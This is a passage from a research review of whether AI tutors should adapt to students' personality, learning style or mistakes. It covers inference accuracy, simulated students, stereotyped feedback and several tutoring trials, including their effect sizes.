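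Two other studies sorted people into groups instead of estimating scores. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, trained a text classifier on 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people to sort them into three levels of each trait. The classifier beat chance in some cases but not all, and did especially well on extraversion when people had been discussing relationships or reflecting on their lives. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that its best accuracy was 61%, that longer histories helped, and that conscientiousness was hard to infer. This is a drawback for tutors because conscientiousness is the Big Five trait most closely linked to grades.

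*Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 and four small models could tell if the writers of essays, Facebook posts and Reddit comments had each trait. Only 13 of 135 tests met a modest standard for recognizing both people who had the trait and people who lacked it. Systems built before large language models answered this kind of yes-or-no question correctly about 60% of the time.

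The models in all these studies are now old, and current ones may be better. Di Cursi and colleagues cite a Czech study in which human judges rated people's personalities more accurately than GPT-4 did, so there was room for improvement. Longer and more personal material should also help. But even a better model is limited by the evidence it has, and a student who types "is it x = −3?" reveals very little about whether they are an introvert.

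We know less about how stable the inferences are. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same transcripts through one model three times, its estimates for each trait agreed closely. This doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since a model can repeat the same mistake, or that a conversation next month would give the same result. The traits also change, and Borchers and colleagues note that they are less stable in younger people, so a profile made at 13 may need replacing well before the student leaves school.

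### What errors do to the gain

In the earlier example, the tutor always identified students correctly as anxious or calm. Now suppose its accuracy is *a*. The two types are still equally common, and method A still beats method B by m + i for anxious students and by m − i for calm ones.

An anxious student gets A with probability *a*, and a calm student gets A by mistake with probability 1 − *a*. Compared with giving everyone B, the average result rises by

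(a(m + i) + (1 − a)(m − i))/2 = (m + (2a − 1)i)/2

Giving everyone A would raise it by m. The gain from adapting is the difference:

((2a − 1)i − m)/2

With perfect accuracy, the formula reduces to the earlier one, (i − m)/2. At 50% accuracy, the tutor is guessing at random, and half of the students don't get the method that is better on average. The gain is zero when the accuracy, a, equals (1 + m/i)/2.

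We need to convert correlations into accuracies to compare the formula with the studies. If the real and inferred scores both follow bell curves and we split each at the middle, the fraction of people placed in the correct half is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the scores. The table uses i = 0.30 and m = 0.10, as in the earlier crossover case.

| How the tutor identifies the type | Correlation | Accuracy | Gain over giving everyone A |
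|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 1.00 | 100% | +0.10 |
| Better than in any of these studies | 0.81 | 80% | +0.04 |
| Just well enough to break even | 0.50 | 67% | 0.00 |
| Chat that assesses personality (Peters and colleagues) | 0.44 | 65% | −0.01 |
| Chat to get to know the person (Peters and colleagues) | 0.22 | 57% | −0.03 |
| Chat with a helpful assistant (Peters and colleagues) | 0.12 | 54% | −0.04 |

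If a tutor infers personality as accurately as an ordinary chat allows, adapting to it works slightly worse than ignoring it, even though the interaction effect in this example is large.

The two-type model slightly understates the gain from adapting, because anxiety varies by degrees and most of the students whom the tutor puts in the wrong half are near the middle, where the choice of method matters least. If the benefit of A rises steadily with anxiety, and the two halves still differ as much on average as the two types did, the gain becomes (ri − m)/2. The tutor then breaks even at a correlation of 0.33 instead of 0.50. Adapting to anxiety inferred from a chat designed to assess personality would give a gain of about 0.02, but using a chat with a helpful assistant would still give a loss of 0.03.

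The tutor could also act only when it is fairly sure. In the two-type example, it should give a student A unless the probability that the student is calm is above 67%. This rule can't do harm on average if the probabilities are right. But Di Cursi and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4's stated confidence was unreliable, so developers would have to check the probabilities against questionnaires.

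Traits are harder to infer from short conversations. When Zhu and colleagues gave a model only the first 100 tokens of text, fewer than 100 words, most correlations fell below 0.06, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 52%. A tutor should therefore use the best uniform method in a first lesson. Errors are even more likely when a tutor combines several traits. If each of the profiling tutor's three labels had a 65% chance of being right and the errors were independent, all three would be right for only about 27% of students.

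### Does a profile change the tutor's plan?

Hatchett, Basu Mallick and colleagues (2026) developed the Personalization Policy Probe in *Learning Context Matters* to test how a learner's profile affects a tutor's plans. They generated 50 imaginary learners using published statistics from a questionnaire on motivation and study habits, so that traits that go together in real students also went together in the profiles. A language model turned the scores into plain sentences, for example that the learner often feels uneasy during exams. All 50 learners had the same goal, to practice evaluating definite integrals.

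The researchers then gave GPT 5.2 a list of 22 teaching strategies and asked it to choose the five most important for each learner. They repeated this 100 times with the profile and 100 times with only the goal. For comparison, two experienced calculus instructors chose five strategies for each characteristic.

Giving the model a learner profile shifted its choices from mostly material-focused strategies, such as worked examples and guided practice, toward learner-focused ones, such as setting goals. This brought its plans closer to the instructors' choices for all 50 learners, and by at least 10% for more than half of them, but a large gap remained.

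It isn't clear that the instructors' plans were better for learning. The two instructors agreed on only about two of the five strategies on average. They also chose strategies for one characteristic at a time, which draws attention to the learner rather than the calculus. The profiles described motivation and habits but not what the learner already knew. For beginners, worked examples, which the model originally tended to choose, have better evidence behind them than most of the alternatives.

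In a second, more worrying experiment, the researchers gave the model one profile with 23 characteristics, eight of them irrelevant, such as having two siblings. They removed each characteristic in turn, measured how much the plan changed, and compared that change with the instructors' ratings of how much the characteristic should matter. Most of the irrelevant characteristics had little influence, but a liking for printed books and an interest in crossword puzzles changed the plan substantially. The learner's use of critical thinking, which the instructors considered important, had almost no effect. Overall, influence and rated importance were nearly unrelated (rank correlation 0.11), but with only 23 characteristics this estimate is very uncertain, and a moderate relationship is still possible.

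The experiment tested plans rather than lessons, and a model may not teach the way it plans. Still, a developer who adds a long profile to a tutor's instructions can't assume the tutor will use the important parts and ignore the rest.

### A tutor that teaches by personality

Developers can also tell the tutor how to respond to each trait. Rooein and colleagues did this in PATS because the tutor in the Verona school showed no sign of adapting by itself. In 281 chat logs, it mostly just answered questions, whatever the student's personality.

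PATS has 17 teaching strategies and assigns some to the high and low ends of each Big Five trait. Students high in openness get real-world examples and varied tasks, while those low in conscientiousness get small steps, game-like exercises and frequent short quizzes. One part of the system picks the trait to focus on, chooses strategies for it and plans how to use them, and another part writes the replies. This does change the teaching, as the researchers judged that the system had put a chosen strategy into practice about 95% of the time in a sample of 100 dialogues.

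To test PATS, the researchers had language models play third-graders with all 32 combinations of high and low traits. The tutor talked with each simulated pupil about ten cartoon pictures and ten children's stories. The researchers gave PATS the pupil's personality, so the test didn't include errors in inferring it. They compared PATS with two simpler tutors, one that had no information about the pupil's personality and one that had the same description of the pupil but no list of strategies.

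The judges, four experienced teachers and three language models, preferred PATS to either alternative, especially for motivation, empathy and fit with the pupil's personality. In a larger comparison, educators recruited online also tended to prefer PATS, but they often disagreed with each other, and only 42% of the recruits passed the attention checks.

These preferences may have little to do with matching. Encouragement and step-by-step help made up about 60% of the strategies PATS used, and a tutor could offer both to every pupil. PATS also planned its strategy before replying, and the simpler tutors didn't. To find out whether personality mattered, the researchers could have given PATS the wrong profile for each pupil, or had it plan without one. If the judges had liked those dialogues just as much, the planning or the encouragement would explain the result.

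### Why simulated students cannot show that people learn more

Rooein and colleagues acknowledge that experiments in real classrooms would provide stronger evidence. They used simulations because they had limited time and access to students, and because simulations let them test many more combinations. Simulations can show whether a tutor follows its instructions, but not whether people learn.

One problem with testing a tutor on simulated students is circularity. The researchers instruct a model to act like an anxious child, and it behaves as anxious children do in its training text, which probably includes responding well to reassurance. If the tutor's strategies rest on the same common beliefs about anxious children, the simulated child will respond well to them whether or not the beliefs are true. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that simulations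 can reduce the differences between learners to stereotypes.

It also describes a "competence paradox," in which developers train models to be broadly capable and then ask them to act as if they knew only part of a subject. A model playing a student who can't solve 5 − 2x = 11 can already solve it, so when it appears to learn the method after a hint, only its performance of the role has changed. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) points out that simulated students who solve too many problems can make poor tutoring look successful.

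Comparisons with real students support these concerns. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, used records of real math tutoring and found that models that were only told to act like students imitated them poorly. Models trained on real dialogues did much better, though still not well. *StudentSim* (2026) cites a study in which teachers found simulated students too attentive, too articulate and emotionally flat. These flaws are serious when simulated students are used to test whether a tutor should reassure anxious children or keep distracted ones on task.

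### The case for using traits anyway

Borchers and colleagues make the most careful case for paying attention to traits. They argue that learning software reacts to what a student did in the last few minutes but ignores tendencies that affect years of study, such as how well someone plans ahead. Conscientiousness predicts grades even after controlling for cognitive ability. They recognize that prediction alone isn't enough, so they want researchers to state in advance which traits should change the effect of which kind of support, then test those hypotheses.

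Their proposal is also more modest than the profiling tutor. They would use traits mainly to decide when to offer support and how to phrase and pace it, rather than to choose a method of instruction. For example, a student who tends to procrastinate might get earlier reminders.

There is some evidence that the same behavior can mean different things for different students. In a study of 507 German seventh-graders learning English with a computer tutor, correcting answers after feedback was associated with better results in one group and worse results in two others. One of those two groups consisted of knowledgeable students who seemed to be rushing, and the other of students with little knowledge and low motivation. The study didn't test whether it helps to tell the rushing students to slow down or to try to motivate the others, though both sound sensible. The groups also differed in prior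 knowledge as well as motivation. Borchers and colleagues say that no study in their field has yet measured a trait in advance, adapted support to it and tested the result.

Some uses of traits can be worthwhile even without a crossover in learning. If students learn equally well from a warm tone and a neutral one, a tutor can use the tone each student likes without reducing learning, and a student who enjoys the lessons may come back for more. Reminders can help some students a lot and others not at all, and unnecessary ones are a nuisance, which is a reason to send them only to students who are likely to benefit. Accessibility is the clearest case, since a blind student needs a description of a diagram, and a student still learning English may need simpler wording in a physics lesson.

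In most of these cases, the tutor doesn't have to infer anything. Students can choose a tone in the settings and change it later, and they or their school can say what they need in order to use the lesson.

### When a guess becomes a stereotype

A false profile may harm the student as well as waste an opportunity, because language models associate descriptions of people with expectations about them. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models write feedback on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. They sent the same essays repeatedly, changing only a sentence that described the student, for instance as Hispanic, unmotivated or having a learning disability.

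Feedback on identical essays varied in line with stereotypes. Students described by race, language or disability often got more praise, less substantive criticism, and comments that assumed limited ability. Names associated with a group had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions. A tutor usually receives an inferred profile as an explicit description, so a wrong guess that a student is unmotivated could affect feedback as much as an accurate description would.

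Tutoring dialogues show similar differences. In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) had five models tutor the same simulated student in mathematics, physics and chemistry while varying what the tutor was told about the student's background. They measured, among other things, whether the tutor recognized mistakes, gave away the answer or suggested a usable next step. The tutoring varied more with the student's first language or immigration background than with gender or family income. More capable tutors weren't fairer, and training in teaching shifted the differences without removing them.

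Neither study measured what students learned. Some adjustments may help, such as using shorter sentences for a student learning English. But leaving out criticism of a weak argument gives any student less guidance on how to improve the essay.

A wrong label could also perpetuate itself, as with the style labels that teachers give pupils. If the tutor infers that a student is low in conscientiousness, it gives them small steps and constant quizzes, so they never get a long task on which to show that they can plan. Some groups would also get certain labels more often than others. Borchers and colleagues note that all of the Big Five except openness differ by gender on average, and that students with jobs are more likely to look like procrastinators.

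They recommend collecting trait data only from students who agree to it, letting those students correct or delete it, and checking that different groups benefit equally. For essay feedback, a developer can go further and give the model the essay without any description of its author. This won't remove the problem entirely, because models can infer a student's identity from the writing itself, as Tan and colleagues point out.

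## Trials of AI tutors that adapt

People who build AI tutors often cite personalization as a reason to expect students to learn from them. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google and Eedi suggest that tutors like the one they tested could help provide "effective, individualized learning support at scale." They also say that pupils who use the "personalized support" on Eedi's mathematics platform, meaning its hints and human tutors, make the equivalent of two extra months of progress. Chung and colleagues, who built and tested the Python tutor in Taipei, go further, concluding that "problem sequencing must be personalized to provide benefits for all students."

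Each of these claims needs its own comparison. To show that individualized help is what works, Google and Eedi would have to compare their tutor with one that gives every pupil the same good explanations. Crediting personalization with the two extra months would require comparing Eedi's platform with the same platform minus the personalization. Chung and colleagues point out that a trial with 2,901 pupils compared the whole platform with schools' existing teaching. Their own claim that problems must be personalized is the hardest to support, because it requires evidence that no fixed sequence would do as well.

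### The Taipei trial

Chung and colleagues tested their tutor in a Python course for high-school students in the first half of 2025. The course had ten modules of video lectures and practice problems. Students who passed the final exam earned a certificate they could use in college applications, so they had a reason to take the course seriously.

Each module had 40 problems, ten at each of four difficulty levels, and students usually had to solve 15 of them. They had to solve each problem before moving on to the next. Half of the students got problems in a fixed order, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each new problem for the other half. Both groups had to solve at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems per module. Both also used the same GPT-4o chatbot, which had instructions not to give away answers.

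Students took a two-hour exam, writing their answers by hand without digital devices. The average score was about 32 out of 100 with the fixed sequence and about 35 with the adaptive one. After adjusting for school, grade and background, Chung and colleagues estimated the gain at 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.28. Each true-or-false question was worth four points, so the average gain was slightly less than the value of one such question.

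That result comes from 770 of the 1,047 enrolled students. The researchers excluded 94 who had dropped out or missed the exam, 29 whom graders had flagged for cheating, and 154 seniors. They had good reason to exclude the seniors, who took a shorter course in which the algorithm began working only about halfway through. But when the researchers included the seniors, the estimated gain fell to between 0.11 and 0.12 and was no longer statistically significant.

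Beginners seemed to benefit most, gaining 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.01 for students who already knew some Python. The difference between the two groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.066), so it is only suggestive. Even if it is real, neither group did worse with adaptive problems (an ordinal interaction), so there is no reason to withhold them from anyone.

The result is also better than most earlier trials would suggest. Chung and colleagues list 31 comparisons of adaptive systems with other ways of choosing material. Four of them used a fixed order of difficulty as the alternative, and none found a significant gain in test scores, though the largest had only 212 students. Many of the positive results came from comparisons with problems in random order, which few teachers would use.

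### How the tutor chose problems

Chung and colleagues estimated mastery from the number of attempts a student needed. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which updates its estimate after each right or wrong answer, doesn't suit this kind of course. Students rarely get a program right on the first try, often because of a typing mistake, and in this course they all had to get it right eventually.

A language model read each student's series of submissions and counted only those that changed the program's logic or approach. It counted adding a check for invalid input, for example, but not adding a space. Counting every submission would be misleading because some students resubmit after every small change. The number of meaningful attempts explained about 14% of the variation in students' learning outcomes, compared with 8% for the total number of submissions.

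The algorithm assumes that each student starts out needing many attempts and gradually approaches a personal minimum. The gap between the two shrinks with every problem:

gap after the problem = gap before × e^(−s(1.2 + d))

Here s is the student's learning speed, between 0.1 and 0.5, and d is the difficulty of the problem, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). Suppose two students begin by needing six meaningful attempts on a typical problem and will eventually need two, so each has a gap of four. One learns slowly (s = 0.1) and the other quickly (s = 0.5). After one easy problem, the slow learner's gap is about 3.5 and the fast learner's is about 2.2.

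The ideal difficulty is easy while more than 60% of the gap remains, medium down to 40%, hard down to 20% and very hard after that. The fast learner is therefore ready for a medium problem after one easy problem, and the slow learner after five.

The tutor starts with a probability for each kind of student and updates these probabilities after every problem. In this example, the model predicts about 5.0 meaningful attempts on the first easy problem for the slow learner and about 3.8 for the fast one. If the two are equally likely at first and the student needs only two attempts, the probability that the student is the fast learner rises from 50% to 66%. The algorithm then simulates the next ten problems many times and picks the difficulty with the best average result.

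Students' conversations with the chatbot help predict how quickly they will learn, mainly at the start of a module. A language model rated whether students in these chats tried to understand the problem or just asked for the answer. These ratings, together with a student's earlier work, helped predict whether the student would learn the next module quickly or slowly. Given one fast and one slow learner, the prediction identified the fast one 72% of the time with signals that language models had extracted from chats and code, and 64% of the time without them.

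Chung and colleagues compared the complete algorithm with a fixed sequence, so their trial doesn't measure how much the signals from chatbot conversations contributed, although they describe it as evidence that those signals are valuable for personalization. In their simulations, where students learned exactly as the model assumed, the algorithm scored 0.942 out of 1 for choosing suitable difficulties with the signals and 0.935 without them, while a fixed sequence scored 0.578. A simpler adaptive tutor that ignored the chats might therefore have produced nearly the same gain in the trial.

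### Converting the gain into months of school

Chung and colleagues report that, by some estimates, a gain of 0.15 standard deviations is equivalent to six to nine months of schooling. They base this on a World Bank method that compares a program's effect with how much students normally learn in a year, which is about 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations in strong school systems such as those of Finland and the United States. A gain of 0.15 is therefore half to three-quarters of a year's learning.

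The arithmetic is correct, but the benchmark is a poor fit for a new programming course. The yearly figures describe broad skills that students have long been building, so one more year adds little relative to the large differences between people. Scores rise much faster in a subject that students have just begun. If, for example, the five-month Python course raised the average exam score by 1.5 standard deviations, a gain of 0.15 would be a tenth of that, or about two weeks of the course.

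The figure of 1.5 is invented. The real one is unknown because students didn't take the exam before the course. Chung and colleagues warn that the conversion may differ between subjects. A gain of 3.5 points out of 100 sounds less impressive than nine months of school, but it is much easier to interpret.

### Was it engagement?

The two groups completed almost the same number of problems, so the gain can't have come from doing more problems. Chung and colleagues looked for another explanation using a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate factor and the part that does not.

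Students with adaptive problems spent more time on the platform and made about 77 more attempts over the course. Students who spent more time or made more attempts also tended to score higher on the exam. The estimated effect was 0.19 standard deviations through time and 0.15 through attempts. Either would account for the whole gain, leaving a direct effect close to zero. A language model also rated the adaptive group's conversations with the chatbot as better, with more questions about how things worked and fewer requests for the answer.

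The researchers conclude that the adaptive sequence worked by keeping students engaged. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that they didn't randomly assign engagement. More determined students may both practice longer and do better on exams. The researchers calculate that a correlation of about 0.3 between unmeasured influences on effort and on exam scores would eliminate the estimated effect.

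The adaptive group may also have put in more effort only because it got harder problems, which take longer and need more attempts even if students are no more absorbed in them. If so, a fixed sequence that required as much work might have helped as much, so the trial doesn't show that problems must be personalized.

### Explaining each learner's own mistake

A tutor can also explain each learner's own mistake instead of repeating a general rule. This is an obvious use of language models because, with older programs, someone had to write a response to every likely mistake in advance.

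In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) tested whether adapting the tutor helps. They recruited 400 American adults who could not write an equation for a word problem about fencing. Each person practiced three similar problems. In one, 500 feet of fencing has to go around a rectangular yard with sides of length x and y, leaving a 10-foot opening for a gate on one of the x sides. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

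After each attempt, participants got one of four kinds of feedback, which the researchers had assigned at random:

- The correct equation only.
- The correct equation with a generic explanation and a diagram.
- The same explanation and diagram, plus two or three sentences about the participant's own mistake, written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.
- A conversation in which the same model asked guiding questions until the participant found the equation or the chat reached a limit.

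They then took a test without any help. The table shows the average scores on three harder versions of the practice problems, and the time people spent practicing.

| Feedback | Average score | Practice time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct equation | 41% | 6.8 minutes |
| Generic explanation | 48% | 6.8 minutes |
| Personalized explanation | 42% | 7.3 minutes |
| Guided correction | 54% | 13.3 minutes |

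People who received personalized explanations scored 0.16 standard deviations lower than those who received generic ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.12, so personalization may have lowered scores somewhat or raised them slightly, but a large benefit is unlikely. Participants rated the personalized feedback slightly more helpful (4.8 versus 4.4 out of 6), though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

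The personalized sentences may have been redundant. Participants could already see their own equation next to the correct one, with an explanation underneath, and many could probably work out what they had missed. Asher and colleagues note that the extra text also gave participants more to process. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from personalized explanations that replace generic ones.

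The guided correction group scored 0.24 standard deviations above the average of the two explanation groups, although the researchers had predicted no benefit. In the published example, a participant begins with x + 2y = 500. The tutor asks for the perimeter without a gate, then whether the gate takes up the whole side, and the participant then finds the answer. Conversations like this led to a correct equation after 131 of 206 mistakes.

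That advantage was only just significant (p = 0.048), and part of it comes from the personalized group's low scores. Compared with generic explanations alone, guided correction added 6 percentage points, or about 0.16 standard deviations. It made no detectable difference on two other questions that went beyond the practiced skills. It also took nearly twice as long, and people given generic explanations might have learned as much if they had spent the extra six minutes on more problems.

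Guided correction is adaptive too, because each question depends on the learner's last answer. But it also made learners try again, broke the problem into smaller steps and encouraged them. Asher and colleagues suggest that developers could write many of the guiding questions in advance for common errors. The benefit may have come from making learners correct the mistake themselves, which a tutor can require of everyone.

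### Fitting a chatbot to a learning style

The tutors in both of these trials adapted to what learners knew or got wrong. *Effects of Personalization in Large Language Model Tutors on Cognitive Load* (Karerwa, Rolon-Merette and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of something closer to the profiling tutor. Forty people studied three mathematics topics with a language-model tutor and took a short quiz after each. For the personalized version, the researchers used a questionnaire to place people in one of two categories they had derived from the Felder-Silverman model of learning styles. They then instructed the tutor to fit its tone, way of communicating and structure of explanations to each person's category.

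People with the personalized tutor answered the quiz questions no more accurately. Their pupils dilated less, which the researchers interpret as lower cognitive load, and three behavioral measures tended toward more active engagement.

With so few people, the similar quiz scores are weak evidence that matching has no effect. If half of the participants used each version, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 0.9 standard deviations. A realistic benefit of matching would be far smaller.

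Lower cognitive load does not necessarily mean more learning. A tutor can make the work easier by removing a pointless difficulty, such as a confusing layout, which is good, but it can also do so by thinking for the student. Karerwa and colleagues recognize that further studies are needed to show whether these changes lead to learning gains over time.

Their comparison also can't show that the load fell because the style was fitted to the person. The personalized tutor had instructions about tone and structure that the other version lacked, and those might have made its explanations clearer for anyone.

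### What a direct test of trait matching would look like

None of these trials gave some learners a tutor that fitted a measured trait and others a tutor that fitted the opposite trait, then compared their results on an unassisted test. Such a trial would be the most direct evidence for or against a crossover with a language-model tutor, and it would not be hard to design. Researchers could follow the steps that Pashler and colleagues set out for learning styles, using a reassuring and a brisk version of the same tutor as the two methods. They should avoid telling students which version was supposed to suit them, because of the expectation effect that Moser and Zumbach found.

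The Taipei trial came close to including such a test. Chung and colleagues randomly gave students one of three versions of the chatbot. One asked them to put the problem in their own words and explain their reasoning. Another emphasized structured, repetitive practice with immediate feedback. The third behaved like a fellow student. Average exam scores were about 0.10 standard deviations lower with the first version than with the third, and about 0.02 lower with the second, but these differences are well within the range of chance.

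This means any one style probably had only a small advantage across learners as a whole. Matching styles to individual learners could still help, and it has the most to offer when no style is better overall. But Chung and colleagues report only the average effect of each version, and their survey asked about motivation and programming experience rather than personality.

A trial would have to be about as large as the one in Taipei to detect even a type-specific advantage of 0.2 standard deviations. With an advantage of that size, perfect matching would improve on the best uniform method by at most 0.1 standard deviations. A smaller advantage would take many more students to detect, and matching would help even less.

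### Whole tutors against human tutors

Larger claims about AI tutoring usually come from trials of complete tutors. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested 2,383 adults on questions modeled on the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate schools. Participants took a 27-question test of mathematical or verbal reasoning, then spent an hour chatting with one of 13 AI tutors, talking to an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching videos unrelated to the exam. They then took a second test with new questions and no help.

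Students with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or between one and two extra correct answers. Students with human tutors improved by about 7 points more than the video group. Northcutt and colleagues conclude that AI and human tutoring were equivalent, meaning that any difference between their average gains was probably less than a quarter of a standard deviation. They found this for mathematics and for both subjects combined, but couldn't establish it for verbal reasoning alone.

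The AI tutors received all of each student's answers to the first test and planned the hour around the mistakes. All the AI and human tutors did this, so we can't tell from the trial how much this adaptation helped. Northcutt and colleagues also acknowledge that no group worked through practice problems alone. To isolate the effect of adaptation, they could have given some students a lesson plan based on another student's mistakes, as Kalyuga and Sweller did with their yoked control groups.

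The trial provides a rare check on whether expert opinion predicts learning. Fifty-one experienced GRE tutors compared pairs of lesson plans without knowing which AI had written them. Their criteria included whether a plan addressed the student's errors and set problems of the right difficulty. The experts clearly preferred some AI tutors to others, and Anthropic's Claude Opus models did especially well.

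Among the 12 AI tutors that taught both subjects, students' average gains ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 percentage points, and chance could easily explain the differences (p = 0.755). Students taught by Claude Opus 5 had the third-lowest average gain, although experts preferred its lesson plans to those of most other tutors. Students taught by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting had the largest average gain. Each average was uncertain by two or three points, so these rankings mean little, and moderate differences in teaching quality could have gone unnoticed.

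Still, the ratings were a poor guide to what students learned in that hour. This weakens other evidence based on expert preferences, such as the teachers' preference for PATS, the tutor that chooses its strategies by the learner's personality. Experts clearly preferred one real lesson plan to another, yet students' learning did not detectably differ. The teachers who preferred PATS were judging dialogues with a simulated pupil, so their preference is even weaker evidence.

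Students also rated the helpfulness of their conversation with the AI tutor on a five-point scale. In their main analyses, Northcutt and colleagues compare these ratings between tutors but don't relate them to learning. Across the 12 tutors, the number of messages students sent was only weakly related to their gains (rank correlation 0.20). In the mathematics sessions, students who solved more practice problems correctly improved more, but they may also have been quicker learners.

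### LearnLM in British classrooms

Google and Eedi's trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools. When pupils got the first question of a unit wrong, they received written hints, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM under supervision. The supervisors checked every LearnLM message before it went out and approved about three-quarters with trivial changes or none.

Chatting with LearnLM or a human tutor helped pupils fix their mistakes much more often than hints did. On a second attempt at the same question, 93% of pupils were right after chatting with LearnLM, 91% after chatting with a human tutor and 65% after a hint. The more important test was the first question on the next topic, which pupils answered before getting any help with it. They got it right 66% of the time after LearnLM, 61% after a human tutor and 56% after a hint.

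LearnLM's lead over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4. Google and Eedi calculate a 94% probability that it was better than the human tutors. Its advantage over hints is more certain. Human supervisors could rewrite any message, so these results are for the model and supervisor together.

Personalization is an unlikely explanation for these results. Pupils in every group, including those given hints, got help specific to their mistake. Unlike the hints, the chats let pupils respond and ask questions. LearnLM also had no information about a pupil's earlier sessions, so it could not have built a profile of that pupil's personality or habits. One human tutor complained that it couldn't greet a pupil it had already helped.

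The supervisors did some of the adapting to individual pupils themselves. About 44% of their edits changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to move on, and about 20% changed the tone. These edits responded to a pupil's mood during the lesson rather than to a stable trait, and the trial didn't test whether they improved learning.

Other trials of whole tutors have been less encouraging. Asher and colleagues cite a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools. Khanmigo raised standardized test scores by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. This was about as much as practice on Khan Academy without generative AI, though many students rarely used the tutor. In another experiment they cite, high-school students whose GPT-4 tutor gave hints instead of answers learned no more than those who practiced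 with a textbook and notes.

The effect of adaptation is also hard to isolate in broader reviews. Chung and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 51 experiments with ChatGPT, which found a positive average effect on learning but large differences between studies. About 70% of the experiments that measured learning lasted eight weeks or less, and a typical group had about 36 students. Because the experiments used the chatbot in such varied ways, their average effect is weak evidence on whether tutors should adapt to their students, and even weaker evidence on which characteristics they should use.

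### The trials side by side

The first four rows of the table compare different versions of a tutor or of its feedback, and the last two compare whole tutors with other kinds of help.

| Study | What the tutor adapted to | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Estimated mastery and learning speed | Same course and chatbot with a fixed problem sequence | Written exam without AI | +0.15 standard deviations |
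| Asher and colleagues, personalized explanations | The learner's mistake | Generic explanation | Test without help | −0.16 standard deviations, not significant |
| Asher and colleagues, guided correction | The learner's mistake and replies | Average of the two explanation groups | Test without help | +0.24 standard deviations on practiced skills, in nearly twice the time |
| Karerwa and colleagues | Learning style from a questionnaire | Tutor without personalization | Short quizzes and pupil dilation | No significant difference in accuracy, lower cognitive load |
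| Northcutt and colleagues | Mistakes on a first test | Unrelated videos or a human tutor | Second test without help | About 6 points better than videos, similar to human tutors |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | The pupil's mistake and replies | Written hints or a human tutor | First question on the next topic | 10 points better than hints, 5.5 points better than human tutors but uncertain |

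## Liking a tutor and learning from it

In the trial by Asher, Cao and Carvalho, people rated personalized explanations slightly more helpful than generic ones but learned no more from them. The difference in ratings could be due to chance, but if results like this are common, learners' preferences may not show what helps them learn.

### Four things to measure

Suppose the student learning linear equations can choose between two half-hour lessons. In one, the tutor solves equations step by step while the student watches. In the other, the student solves a mixture of equations and the tutor corrects the mistakes. A researcher comparing the lessons could record four things:

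- Preference, meaning which lesson the student would choose.
- Enjoyment, meaning how pleasant the student found the lesson.
- The feeling of learning, meaning how much the student thinks they learned. Psychologists often ask for a prediction of a later test score, which they call a judgment of learning.
- Learning itself, meaning the student's score on a later unassisted test.

A student might choose to watch a lesson, enjoy it, expect to get eight out of ten equations right, and get four right a week later. After a different lesson, the same student might expect to get five right and get six. A researcher who recorded only the student's choice, enjoyment and expected score would recommend the first lesson, even though the second led to a higher score.

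Preference is the easiest of the four to collect. Pashler and colleagues found ample evidence that children and adults will say how they like to receive information if asked. Researchers often mix the first three together. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, for instance, the questions on "feeling of learning" covered enjoyment, perceived learning, the instructor's effectiveness and whether students wanted all their courses taught that way. A high score could mean that students felt they had learned a lot, or only that they enjoyed the session.

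### Why an easy lesson can feel like a good one

People tend to assume they will remember information that was easy to take in. Psychologists call this ease fluency. A student who watches someone solve 5 − 2x = 11 by writing −2x = 6 and then x = −3 can follow every line, and may conclude that they could have written the lines themselves. A test requires them to write the lines, which they don't practice by watching.

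In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013) had students watch one of two short videos in which an instructor explained the same scientific concept. The instructor spoke smoothly and looked at the camera in one video, and read haltingly from notes in the other. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember about twice as much as those who saw the halting one, but the two groups remembered about the same amount.

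A method that feels worse can also teach more. Robert Bjork, one of Pashler's co-authors, introduced the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but improve later performance. Examples include recalling a method from memory instead of rereading it (retrieval practice), spreading practice over several days (spacing), and working on different kinds of problem in an unpredictable order (mixed practice). All three produce more mistakes and hesitation during practice, which students can easily take as a sign that they aren't learning.

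*Learning Concepts and Categories* (Kornell and Bjork, 2008) compared two ways of ordering paintings for students to study. Students looked at six paintings by each of 12 artists. For half of the artists, the six paintings came one after another, and for the other half, they were mixed with paintings by other artists. The students then saw new paintings by the same artists and had to say who had painted them. In the first experiment, they were right about 61% of the time for artists studied in mixed order and 35% for artists studied one at a time. Asked afterwards, more than three-quarters said that studying one artist at a time had worked at least as well as mixing them.

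This result is also relevant to the tracking tutor. If it sets ten equations in a row with a negative coefficient, the student knows to expect a minus sign in each one. Ten correct answers may then lead both the tutor and the student to overestimate what the student can do in an exam, where such equations appear without warning.

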